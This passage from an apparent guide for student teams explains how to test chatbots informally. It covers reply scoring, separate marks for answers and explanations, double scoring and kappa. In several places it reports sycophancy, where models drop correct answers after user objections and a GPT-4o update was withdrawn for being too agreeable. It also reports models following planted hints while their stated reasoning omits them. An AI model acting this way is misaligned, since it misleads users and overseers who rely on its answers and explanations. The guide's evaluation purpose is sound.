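| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A tester who only asked "are you sure?" would conclude that GPT-5 mini sticks to its answers and Haiku changes them, while one who stated an opinion would conclude nearly the reverse. Models changed their answers most on questions they had answered inconsistently across attempts, but they sometimes changed consistent answers too. Sonnet 5 had said in all 21 of its first attempts that it was acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it, but it reversed its answer after one fairly confident objection.

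The moral questions have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a changed answer is either a correction or a mistake. Haiku changed correct answers more readily than wrong ones, usually without writing out any new working. Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite, and under most of the polite objections, the share of its replies with written calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%. At least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. A team that counted only changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's switches to wrong answers. Nine of the 11 models ran with reasoning mode off or at its minimum, so the results may not hold for chatbots that reason at length before replying.

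Chatbots are more likely to abandon a correct answer when a tester keeps challenging it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions that they answered correctly even when the order of the options changed. All three abandoned their correct answers more often after several rounds of pressure than after one.

Teams should therefore score the first reply. A team that also wants to study how the chatbot responds to objections should send the same objection after both right and wrong answers, and record the direction of each change. As a control, it should ask the question a second time in the same conversation without objecting.

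### Choosing which results to show

People tend to post screenshots of chatbots' surprising answers, not their ordinary correct ones. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to 凤凰网科技. If only one user in a million got an absurd answer, that would still produce 1,200 absurd answers a week, enough to fill a social media feed. A screenshot shows that a chatbot failed once, but not how often it got the question right.

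Choosing when to stop has the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven of Opper's ten runs. If its true success rate is 70%, a sceptic who asks up to five times and stops at the first failure has an 83% chance of getting one ($1 - 0.7^5$). An enthusiast who asks up to five times and stops at the first success has a 99.8% chance ($1 - 0.3^5$). Each can then post a genuine screenshot that supports their view. A team can avoid this by deciding on the questions and the number of runs before starting, and by reporting every run, including dull and discarded ones.

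Students in a class have an extra reason to select failures, because a strange failure makes a better presentation than ten correct answers. Shehu and colleagues say that their students deliberately looked for interesting failures, so the students' questions don't represent what people normally ask. A team can choose questions this way as long as it discloses this.

### Reading too much into a result

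A fluent, friendly reply looks like the product of thought. Mitchell illustrates the problem with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror, and the robot is running a program. This mistake is especially easy to make with chatbots because companies adjust the tone of replies directly. In January 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2's hidden instructions to make it more conversational, and users can set its warmth and use of emoji. A chatbot can therefore start to sound more thoughtful without reasoning any better. Teams can reduce the influence of tone by marking the answer against the key before reading the explanation.

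A chatbot may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test that works well for people. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, and the score would tell us very little about its intelligence. Ivanova describes a real case in which researchers found that GPT-2 could not reliably choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds...", and GPT-3 also struggled. But the people they were compared with got instructions, 40 practice sentences and feedback on every answer, while the models got only the sentence. When another researcher first gave a later model a few example sentences, the model did better than the people.

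Success can mislead in the same way. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models had theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but the label says "chocolate", and the model must infer that a person who sees only the label will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 got 90% right. Tomer Ullman then altered such stories, for instance by making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 did much worse than chance on the altered stories, and its score fell to 35% when Kosinski added controls of this kind. Ivanova adds that GPT-4 later scored 90% even with the controls, but the stories and the criticism were online by then, so its success was hard to interpret.

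Kosinski had not tested any people on the stories either. People made plenty of mistakes in the soup, riddle and car wash studies, though testers commonly assume that a puzzle they find easy is easy for everyone. A team can check by giving its questions to classmates who haven't seen them, with the same instructions and no hints. If the classmates get a question wrong as often as the chatbot does, the failure isn't unique to machines.

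### Doesn't informal testing find what benchmarks miss?

Defenders of informal testing can reply that it keeps finding real failures. Shehu and colleagues argue that students' questions and conversations show things that benchmarks usually leave out, including how a chatbot handles vague requests, when it refuses, and whether it sticks to a wrong answer. For example, one person's post about the car wash question led researchers to a widespread weakness. Companies' own checks can also miss problems. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, withdrew the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable, and then published an account of what it had missed.

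Informal tests can uncover real failures, but they don't justify conclusions about how common a failure is or what causes it. The crowds around Clever Hans correctly saw that the horse stopped tapping at the right number, but they misunderstood why.

Suppose a team asks a chatbot 50 questions, and the chatbot has a 10% chance of failing each one. The team will see about five failures. If it asks those five questions again, the chatbot will probably get four or five right, and the apparent weakness will vanish. The sensible approach is to explore informally first, with hints and arguments allowed, and write down a hunch. The team can then test the hunch with new questions under fixed conditions, and leave the exploratory questions out of the score.

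### Advice from the study of babies and animals

For the NeurIPS lecture, Mitchell took six principles from psychologists' long experience of testing subjects that can't explain themselves. The second column below lists ways a team with only a chat window might apply them.

| Mitchell's principle | What a student team can do |
|---|---|
| Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in the subject | Ignore tone and confidence when marking answers |
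| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations | Name another way to get the right answer, then write a question on which it would fail |
| Vary the questions to test robustness and generalisation | Change surface details, then relevant facts |
| Be curious about the mechanism | Compare explanations and patterns of error; the model's internals are out of reach |
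| Distinguish performance from competence | Check separately that the chatbot can read the format and knows the facts |
| Analyse failures and welcome negative results | Sort the wrong answers by type, and report hunches that came to nothing |

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important and shows how long it can take to apply. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top after being helped. When they varied the bouncing, the babies' choices followed the bounce. The original team disputed this with new experiments, but a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. Before running its test, a student team can ask another team to look for unintended features of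 the questions that could explain a chatbot's answers.

Ivanova's ten pieces of advice largely agree with Mitchell's. They tell researchers to look for shortcuts, use controls, try more than one kind of test, avoid assuming that models solve problems as people do, and not jump to conclusions. A team can do all of that through a chat window. One useful control is to remove the essential clue from a question but keep the same answer choices. On an older test of common sense, models still chose the right answer more often than chance after researchers deleted half of each sentence, so the remaining words must have contained clues to some of the answers.

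Two more items are to test people on the same questions as the model and to give both similar conditions. A team can do this too, though it needs to decide what "similar" means. For example, if the classmates get a practice question, the chatbot should get one too.

Teams can only partly follow Ivanova's advice to consider what the model learned in training, because they have to guess what the training text contained. Ivanova also warns against making new questions through minor changes to famous ones. The example given is changing "trophy" to "prize", which keeps the answer the same, so the warning doesn't seem to rule out the altered riddles, where the answer changes.

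The remaining item is not to rely too much on questions from online workers or automatic generators. Ivanova recommends "extreme caution" about letting a language model write the questions or mark the answers. A model may write questions that are easier for it because they resemble its training text, and its marking may be least reliable on the questions that are hardest for it. This is the easiest of the ten items to break, because a team short of time can have the chatbot it is testing write 50 questions and mark the answers.

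## Why score the explanation separately from the answer?

A two-part score gives a response one mark for the answer and another for the explanation. The answer mark alone can mislead, because a chatbot can reach a right answer by luck or a shortcut, or use a sound method and make a mistake at the end. The George Mason students scored responses this way, although most of the gap they found between the two marks came from one team. The study of grid puzzles that gave Shehu the idea provides stronger support for scoring the two separately.

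### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a team asks about 20 closed lockers, numbered 1 to 20. Someone opens every locker whose number is divisible by three, then closes every locker with an even number. How many are open at the end? The answer is three (numbers 3, 9 and 15). The table shows four invented replies.

| Answer | Explanation | Reply | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | Three. Lockers 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 open, then 6, 12 and 18 close. | The chatbot may have worked it out |
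| Right | Invalid | Three. Six lockers open, and half of all lockers are even, so half of the six close. | A shortcut happened to work |
| Wrong | Valid | Four. Lockers 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 open, then 6, 12 and 18 close. | The chatbot had a sound method but miscounted |
| Wrong | Invalid | Six. Six lockers open, and multiples of three are never even. | No sign of the ability on this question |

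A right answer with a valid explanation is the best evidence of reasoning, but a chatbot may have memorised both, so the team still needs matched pairs. The shortcut in the second reply would fail with ten lockers. Three would open and one of those would close, leaving two open, but halving three gives one and a half.

When an answer is marked wrong but its explanation is valid, the answer key can also be wrong, so the team should check the key first. When the answer and explanation are both wrong, the explanation may still show what happened, for example that the chatbot misread the question.

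### What an average hides

Averaging the two marks gives half credit both to a lucky answer and to a sound method with a small mistake. The four imaginary chatbots below each answered ten questions and averaged 70%.

| Chatbot | Right, valid | Right, invalid | Wrong, valid | Wrong, invalid | Answers / explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 70% / 70% |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% / 40% |
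| C | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% / 100% |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 70% / 70% |

B gets every answer right but would probably do badly if the questions changed. C uses a sound method every time and mainly needs to check its work. Reporting the two percentages separately reveals both problems but doesn't distinguish A from D, so a team should report all four counts.

### A study of 480 grid puzzles

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) scores answers and explanations separately on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles similar to ARC but easier for people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The set has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside".

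The study tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw each puzzle either as an image or as text, with a digit for each colour (such as 1 for blue). In the main comparison, they could also write and run computer code. Each model had to return a rule in words and a finished grid. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers and described their rules.

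The team then sorted the rules into three classes. A correct and intended rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. A correct but unintended rule fits the examples without using that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. A second person reviewed every classification. In a separate check on a sample, pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time.

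The table shows how often each solver produced the right grid and what kinds of rule accompanied the right grids. The models' results are for text.

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
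| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

On answers alone, o3 slightly outperformed people. But about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's right answers.

### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one puzzle, each grid contains several coloured objects, and the rule is to remove the highest and the lowest. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave essentially the same rule, and Beger and colleagues classed both as correct and intended.

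Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two on the list. This fit all the examples, so it counted as correct but unintended. However, it gave the wrong grid when Gemini applied it to the new puzzle. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit all the examples, so it counted as incorrect.

A rule about colour numbers can fit by accident. In a simplified case, three objects of equal size form a column of blue, grey and red, which the text version writes as 1, 5 and 2. Removing the top and bottom objects leaves grey, and so does removing the two objects with the lowest numbers. But if the column runs grey, blue, red (5, 1, 2), the first rule leaves blue and the second leaves grey. People who saw only colours could not have come up with the second rule.

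An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, put their numbers in order and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, so scoring only the answer would have given Claude full credit for understanding "middle".

Some right answers were closer to guesses. One puzzle had only two plausible solutions, with a light blue line either along the top of the grid or down the right side. A model that didn't understand the puzzle would still be right about half the time.

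### When the rule was better than the grid

When the puzzles were presented as images, the models' scores fell sharply, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 stated the rule on 40.0% of the puzzles and solved 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%.

The next table sorts o3's 480 responses into four outcomes, counting only the intended rule as valid. The counts are recalculated from the published percentages.

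| Format | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, other rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, other or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 264 | 99 | 11 | 106 |
| Images | 98 | 42 | 94 | 246 |

With text, o3 produced 99 right grids without stating the intended rule and only 11 wrong grids while stating it, so its answer score overstated how often it found the concept. With images, wrong grids with the intended rule were more common than right grids without it, so the answer score understated how often the concept was found. Poor vision seems to have been the main cause. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as the wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object, in 49% of o3's image responses and 77% of Gemini's. A team that looked only at grids could easily have mistaken these errors for poor reasoning.

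### How firm are these results?

Because the main results come from one attempt at each puzzle, Beger and colleagues also ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, using text and no code. The overall scores varied little, but each model's rule fell into the same class on all three attempts for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. The overall percentages are therefore fairly reliable, but o3 might well have found the intended rule for the top-and-bottom puzzle on another attempt.

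The human data are less complete, which makes the comparison with o3 less certain. The earlier study didn't collect rules from people who got the grid wrong, so nobody knows how often people found the right rule but made a mistake drawing the grid. Nearly 19% of the rules that came with right grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises people's share of unintended or incorrect rules from about 7% to 8.9%. In the very unlikely case that all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

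People also saw images, whereas the models in this comparison read digits, and people given digits might have used the same number tricks as the models. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that AI companies and researchers have used high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the scores alone don't support that claim.

All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Some newer results suggest that one right answer is still weak evidence that a model has found the general rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, each with ten grids to solve instead of one. The best openly downloadable model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. At least one model solved all ten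 grids in 69% of the puzzles, so most of the failures weren't due to impossible questions. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, which may be more consistent.

### Does the explanation show how the chatbot got the answer?

A valid explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, just as a student can copy an answer from a friend and then write a valid proof. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that leads to the answer from reasoning that merely accompanies an answer the model took straight from the question.

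A chatbot writes its reply from start to finish, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes before it, even when both are in the same reply. If the tester asks for an explanation later, the model's input includes its earlier answer, and it may write a justification to fit that answer.

The text that reasoning mode displays comes before the answer and could have shaped it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that such text may be more faithful than the explanation in the final reply. But Shehu and colleagues point out that consumer chatbots may shorten or filter the explanations people see. A team should therefore ask for the explanation in the original question, always in the same position, and score the three kinds of explanation separately.

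Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in the question, such as a suggested wrong answer, then checking whether the model follows it and whether its reasoning mentions it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them, and may keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Other tests insert mistakes into the reasoning or replace it with filler. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) explains that if the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. The two papers give opposite accounts of whether larger models tend to be more faithful, so a team shouldn't assume that a better chatbot gives more faithful explanations.

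Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's rule matched the grid it produced, whether or not the grid was correct. With text inputs, the two matched in 98% of o3's responses, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. They take this as evidence that the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles. The matches do rule out that the models were writing unrelated rules. But a model could settle on a grid while reasoning and then write a matching rule to describe it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an account of why a model gave its answer.

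In a later study, *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether models stick to a rule they have stated correctly. They gave 400 puzzles from the original ARC set to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each puzzle, the model had to write a program that carried out the rule. In separate conversations, it had to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, invent a pair of its own, and work backwards from a finished grid. A program is an unusually clear explanation because researchers can run it and compare the result with the model's other responses.

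When the program passed the puzzle's own examples, it agreed with the other response 99.1% of the time if that response was right, but only 21.1% of the time if it was wrong. Much of this gap is expected, because a correct program will almost always agree with a right response and disagree with a wrong one. Still, the figures show that the models made mistakes their own programs would have avoided. The models may have ignored a rule they knew, or they may have inferred a different rule in each conversation, which would fit the changes between attempts in the earlier study. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort, and they might be more consistent if given more.

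Student teams can't run most of these tests through a chat window, but they can change the fact the chatbot says was decisive. *Position* (2026) describes this method, which is essentially a matched pair based on the explanation. If a chatbot says to drive because the car has to be at the car wash, the team can ask it the gift-card question. If it still says to drive, its stated reason probably didn't determine its answer. If it switches to walking, the explanation becomes more credible, though one pair doesn't prove it.

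Even an unfaithful explanation is worth marking, because people read chatbots' explanations and reuse them in their own work. Teams should describe the mark as a judgement of the justification the chatbot gave.

### A short marking rubric

Markers need more than an impression that an explanation sounds right. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged chatbots' solutions to problems about digital circuits. On seven questions for which no chatbot matched the official solution, students called a wrong response correct in 68% of their judgements. They had to say which model was right, which may have discouraged them from rejecting every response, but plausible explanations seem to have persuaded many of the students.

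A team should therefore write down the facts or steps that a valid explanation needs before it starts testing. For the lockers, the explanation has to identify which lockers open and which of those close again. The marker can then apply these rules:

| What the marker finds | Explanation mark |
|---|---|
| The steps are sound, keep to the question's rules and lead to the answer given | 1 |
| A necessary step is false, or the explanation breaks or invents a rule | 0 |
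| The steps lead to a different answer, and no simple slip explains the difference | 0 |
| There is no explanation, or it only repeats the answer | Blank, counted as "missing" |
| The explanation is too unclear to judge | Blank, counted as "unclear" |
| There is a harmless slip, such as a typing error or a wrong name that changes nothing | 1 |
| The method is sound, but a slip in counting or copying makes the answer wrong | 1, noted as "slip"; the answer gets 0 |
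| The method is unexpected, but it follows from the facts in the question | 1, noted as "unexpected" |

The students' definition requires the explanation to agree with the answer, so a strict reading of it would give no credit for a sound method with a slip. An exception for slips is worth making because it lets the marker distinguish a chatbot that miscounts from one that misunderstands. It should cover only mistakes that the marker can point to exactly. In the locker example, the marker can see that the chatbot listed the right lockers but counted four instead of three.

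The team should leave the score blank when an explanation is missing, because a zero would count it as bad reasoning. The team should also report how many explanations are missing, since leaving out many of them can distort the score, as the human data on ConceptARC show. If the team asks for missing explanations afterwards, it should report their scores separately.

Some explanations contradict themselves. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro misreading a diagram in a physics question, then describing it correctly near the end and choosing the right answer. The study counted such cases as right answers with flawed reasoning. Teams can sensibly score the final version if the chatbot clearly withdraws its earlier mistake, and give the explanation no marks if it leaves the contradiction unresolved.

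Formatting slips can also lower the answer mark. Beger and colleagues counted a grid as wrong if it wasn't in the format they requested. When they accepted other formats, Claude's score on text puzzles without code rose from 60.2% to 72.5%. Unless a question tests whether the chatbot follows formatting instructions, the team should accept any answer whose meaning is clear.

### Isn't an unusual rule still reasoning?

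A model that finds a complicated rule to fit every example has arguably reasoned quite well. Gemini's rule about size and colour numbers was strange, but working it out took more than recall. The numbers were also part of the input Gemini received, and nobody had told it to ignore them. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the ones the puzzles' designers intended, not as wrong.

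The objection also changes the comparison with people, because most of the difference between o3 and people comes from unintended rules. These accompanied 20.9% of o3's right answers and 3.2% of people's, while incorrect rules accompanied 6.3% and 4.1%. Anyone who accepts every rule that fits the examples will therefore find only a small difference between o3 and people on the puzzles they solved.

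Mondorf and colleagues provide some further support for the objection. They found that models tended to have similar internal representations of puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the puzzles looked quite different. The models seem to form their own general categories, which only partly match the concepts the designers had in mind. But the researchers haven't shown that the models use these categories to solve the puzzles.

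Unusual rules are a problem because they tend to fail when an irrelevant detail changes. In one set of puzzles, shapes overlap like sheets of paper and the solver has to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the area around it. This rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all the test grids for that puzzle, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly uncovered.

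Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC's first public evaluation set with symbols such as & and @. GPT-5.2's scores on two attempts fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. This suggests that the model relied partly on the digits, although the symbols may also have been harder to read.

Whether an unusual rule should count depends on what the team claims to be testing. Gemini's rule is a success if the claim is that a chatbot can find a rule that fits the evidence, but a failure if the claim is that it recognises "top" and "bottom", even when the rule happens to give the right grid. A team that asks chatbots to guess rules should therefore keep "unintended" as a separate class.

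This problem mostly disappears when the question states all its rules, as the locker question does. Any method that follows from those rules is valid, however odd it looks. If the marker isn't sure whether a method is sound, the team can work through it on a second version of the question, like the ten-locker version used to check the shortcut.

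## How much do two independent scorers improve the scores?

Two people can apply the same rubric to the same explanation and give it different marks. One may overlook a false step, or expect more detail before accepting a reason. In double scoring, two people mark every response without seeing each other's marks. Adjudication then settles their disagreements by a stated procedure. If the scorers make mistakes independently, double scoring with adjudication can remove more than two-thirds of the marking errors. It can't remove a mistake they both make, and shared mistakes also make their agreement look better than it should.

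### From rubric to final mark

A team with two scorers and a third member to adjudicate can work in seven steps:

1. Agree on the answer key and the rubric for explanations.
2. Practise on about ten spare responses that won't count, and rewrite any rule that the scorers read differently.
3. Remove the chatbots' names and shuffle the responses.
4. Mark every response separately, without discussing it.
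5. Record both marks, and never overwrite them.
6. Calculate how often the scorers agreed.
7. Give the disagreements to the adjudicator, and record the final mark in a third column.

Two studies of mathematical proofs written by AI models followed most of these steps. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had four judges grade models' attempts at the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students write full proofs. Each judge took three problems, so two judges graded every problem independently. The judges practised on the previous year's problems and used a fixed marking scheme. Student teams should also divide the work by question rather than by chatbot, so that a strict scorer lowers every chatbot's marks equally. If a strict scorer marked only Claude's replies, Claude would look worse than the rest.

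In the second study, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Four judges first marked about 300 proofs as a pilot, with roughly a third marked by two people. The team then rewrote unclear instructions before the main round. Judges could also flag a mark as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the proofs.

Hiding the chatbots' names stops scorers from favouring one they like. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, replaced their models' names with labels such as "Agent A", and kept changing which model had which label so that scorers couldn't form an opinion of Agent A. Petrov and colleagues hid the names at first, but the judges could partly tell which models had written the solutions added later, which included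 those from all four top models. The judges' expectations might have raised these models' scores a little, but could hardly explain the whole gap between their 8 to 12.6 points out of 42 and the other models' 2 or less.

Scorers can recognise a chatbot by its style even when its name is hidden. In the grid puzzle study by Beger and colleagues, people's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and columns. A student scorer may recognise one chatbot by its emoji and another by its greeting. Pasting the replies as plain text and cutting the greetings removes some of these clues without changing the explanation.

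A second person who reviews the first person's mark is not an independent scorer, because the reviewer starts from an answer and has to find a reason to reject it. If the first scorer wrongly accepted a step, the reviewer sees it already approved. Beger and colleagues used this kind of review for their main classifications of rules, so they couldn't tell from those how often two people working separately would agree. To find out, they had four people independently classify a sample of rules.

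For a systematic review, medical researchers gather all the studies on a question and copy the results out of each one. According to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, two people who copy the results independently seem to make fewer errors than one person whose work a second person checks, although few studies have compared the two methods directly.

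Adjudication needs its own rules. Suppose a chatbot explains its answer to the locker question by saying, "Only odd multiples of three stay open, and there are three of them." One scorer accepts this, but the other rejects it because the rubric requires the explanation to identify which lockers open and which close again. The adjudicator might decide that the sentence identifies them well enough, add that ruling to the rubric, and check every other locker explanation against it. Without that check, two chatbots could get different marks for the same reasoning.

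The adjudicator should see the response, the key and both scorers' reasons, but not who gave which mark. Scorers can instead settle disagreements by discussion, as in the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues. Discussion works for simple oversights, but when the disagreement is a matter of judgement, the more confident scorer may win.

### What the second mark is worth

Suppose two scorers each get 10% of the yes-or-no marks wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 responses, both will be wrong on one, on average (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). They will disagree on 18, because each will be the only one wrong on nine (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). If the adjudicator is right 90% of the time, 1.8 of those 18 will end up wrong. The total is then 2.8 wrong marks per 100, compared with ten for a single scorer.

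If three people marked every response and took a majority vote, they would do equally well but would need 300 marks instead of 218. The saving depends on a good adjudicator, and disputed responses are probably harder to mark than most. An adjudicator who is right on seven disputes in ten leaves 6.4 wrong marks in 100. One who is right on only half leaves ten, the same as a single scorer.

Marking errors also push scores towards the middle. If a chatbot gives 80 valid explanations and 20 invalid ones, a scorer who is wrong 10% of the time will accept 72 of the valid ones and two of the invalid ones, for a score of 74%. A chatbot with 60 valid explanations out of 100 will score 58%. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to 16, even though the scorer favours neither chatbot.

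The table compares four ways of marking, assuming that each person is wrong 10% of the time.

| Method | Marks left wrong | Score of a chatbot that deserves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 10% | 74% |
| Two scorers and an adjudicator | 2.8% | 78% |
| The same, but the scorers share half their mistakes | 6.2% | 76% |
| Two scorers, keeping the lower mark | 15.4% | 65% |

Khan and colleagues used the last method, keeping the lower of two marks, because they considered undeserved credit worse than undeserved criticism. An invalid explanation then passes only if both scorers miss the problem, but a valid one fails if either scorer makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time. Adjudication is better for a team that wants to know how often a chatbot explains itself well.

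A different calculation applies when scorers use a scale, such as 0 to 7 points, and the team averages their marks. Let *r* be the reliability of one scorer, meaning the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between responses. If two scorers are equally reliable and their errors are independent, *r* is also the correlation between their marks. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

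$$r_2 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The formula works because independent errors partly cancel. With *r* = 0.6, real differences account for 60% of the variation in single marks and errors for 40%. Averaging two marks halves the error part to 20 but leaves the real differences at 60, so the reliability becomes 60/80, or 0.75. With *r* = 0.8, averaging raises the reliability only to 0.89, so a second scorer helps less when single marks are already reliable.

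For *k* scorers, the formula becomes $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how people and models judge answers, reports a reliability of 0.571 for one person's grade and 0.802 for a panel's average. With $r = 0.571$, the formula gives 0.73 for two scorers and 0.80 for three. The comparison with the panel's 0.802 is approximate because the study used a different statistic for the panel.

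### Mistakes that both scorers make

If the answer key is wrong, two careful scorers will apply it and agree on every wrong mark. For example, if the key accepts only 15 for the students' bookshelf question, both scorers will mark the equally defensible 20 wrong. Adjudication won't catch the error, because the adjudicator sees only the answers the scorers disagree on.

In the riddle study, switching between a narrow and a wide answer key changed people's score on genuine riddles by almost 14 points, even though the two coders agreed well under both keys. They independently marked all the people's responses with each key, and their kappas for whether an answer was right were 0.79 to 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement, and 1 is perfect.)

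Scorers can also overlook the same things. Suppose each is still wrong on 10% of the marks, but half of those mistakes are shared. They will then disagree less often, on about 9.5% of responses instead of 18%, but the final marks will contain more errors, 6.2% instead of 2.8%.

This matters for the error rate reported by Dekoninck and colleagues. Two judges marked about 10% of their proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, and independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

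$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.05, so each judge would be wrong about one time in 20. But the coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in a proof. If an error is subtle enough for one judge to miss, a second has a fair chance of missing it too, and the two would then agree that a bad proof was correct. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 5%.

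A team can look for shared mistakes by rechecking a few responses the scorers agreed on, especially when several chatbots were marked wrong for giving the same answer to a question. It can also ask someone who didn't write the questions to solve them before seeing the key.

### Cohen's kappa, worked twice

Two scorers can agree often without reading anything. If each marks 90% of explanations "valid" at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

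$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of responses on which the scorers agreed, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "valid" marks. Kappa is 1 when the scorers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose scorers A and B mark two sets of 40 explanations.

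| Set | Both say valid | Both say invalid | Only A says valid | Only B says valid | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 80% | 0.47 |
| Second | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 0.28 |

In the first set, A accepted 31 of the 40 explanations and B accepted 29. By chance, they would both say "valid" with probability 31/40 × 29/40 = 0.562, and both say "invalid" with probability 9/40 × 11/40 = 0.062. The expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 0.624. Their observed agreement was 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.624)/(1 − 0.624) = 0.47. This means the scorers achieved just under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

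In the second set, each scorer accepted 37 of 40. Chance agreement is 37/40 × 37/40 + 3/40 × 3/40 = 0.861, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.861)/(1 − 0.861) = 0.28.

The second pair agreed more often but has a lower kappa, because nearly all its agreement is on valid explanations, where the scorers would often agree by chance. Each scorer rejected three explanations, with only one in common. In the first set, A rejected nine and B rejected 11, with six in common. If the purpose of the test is to find bad explanations, the first pair did better.

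But 0.28 is also very unstable, because with so few invalid explanations, a single response can change how reliable the scorers appear. If A had rejected one of the two explanations that only A accepted, kappa would have risen to 0.53. If both scorers had accepted the one explanation they both rejected, agreement would have stayed at 90%, but kappa would have fallen to −0.05.

Published studies contain more extreme cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two people checked 100 edited stories. One said "yes" to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed on 98%. Chance alone would also have produced 98% agreement, so kappa was zero. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts checked labels on the recorded reasoning of AI systems. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels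 were correct.

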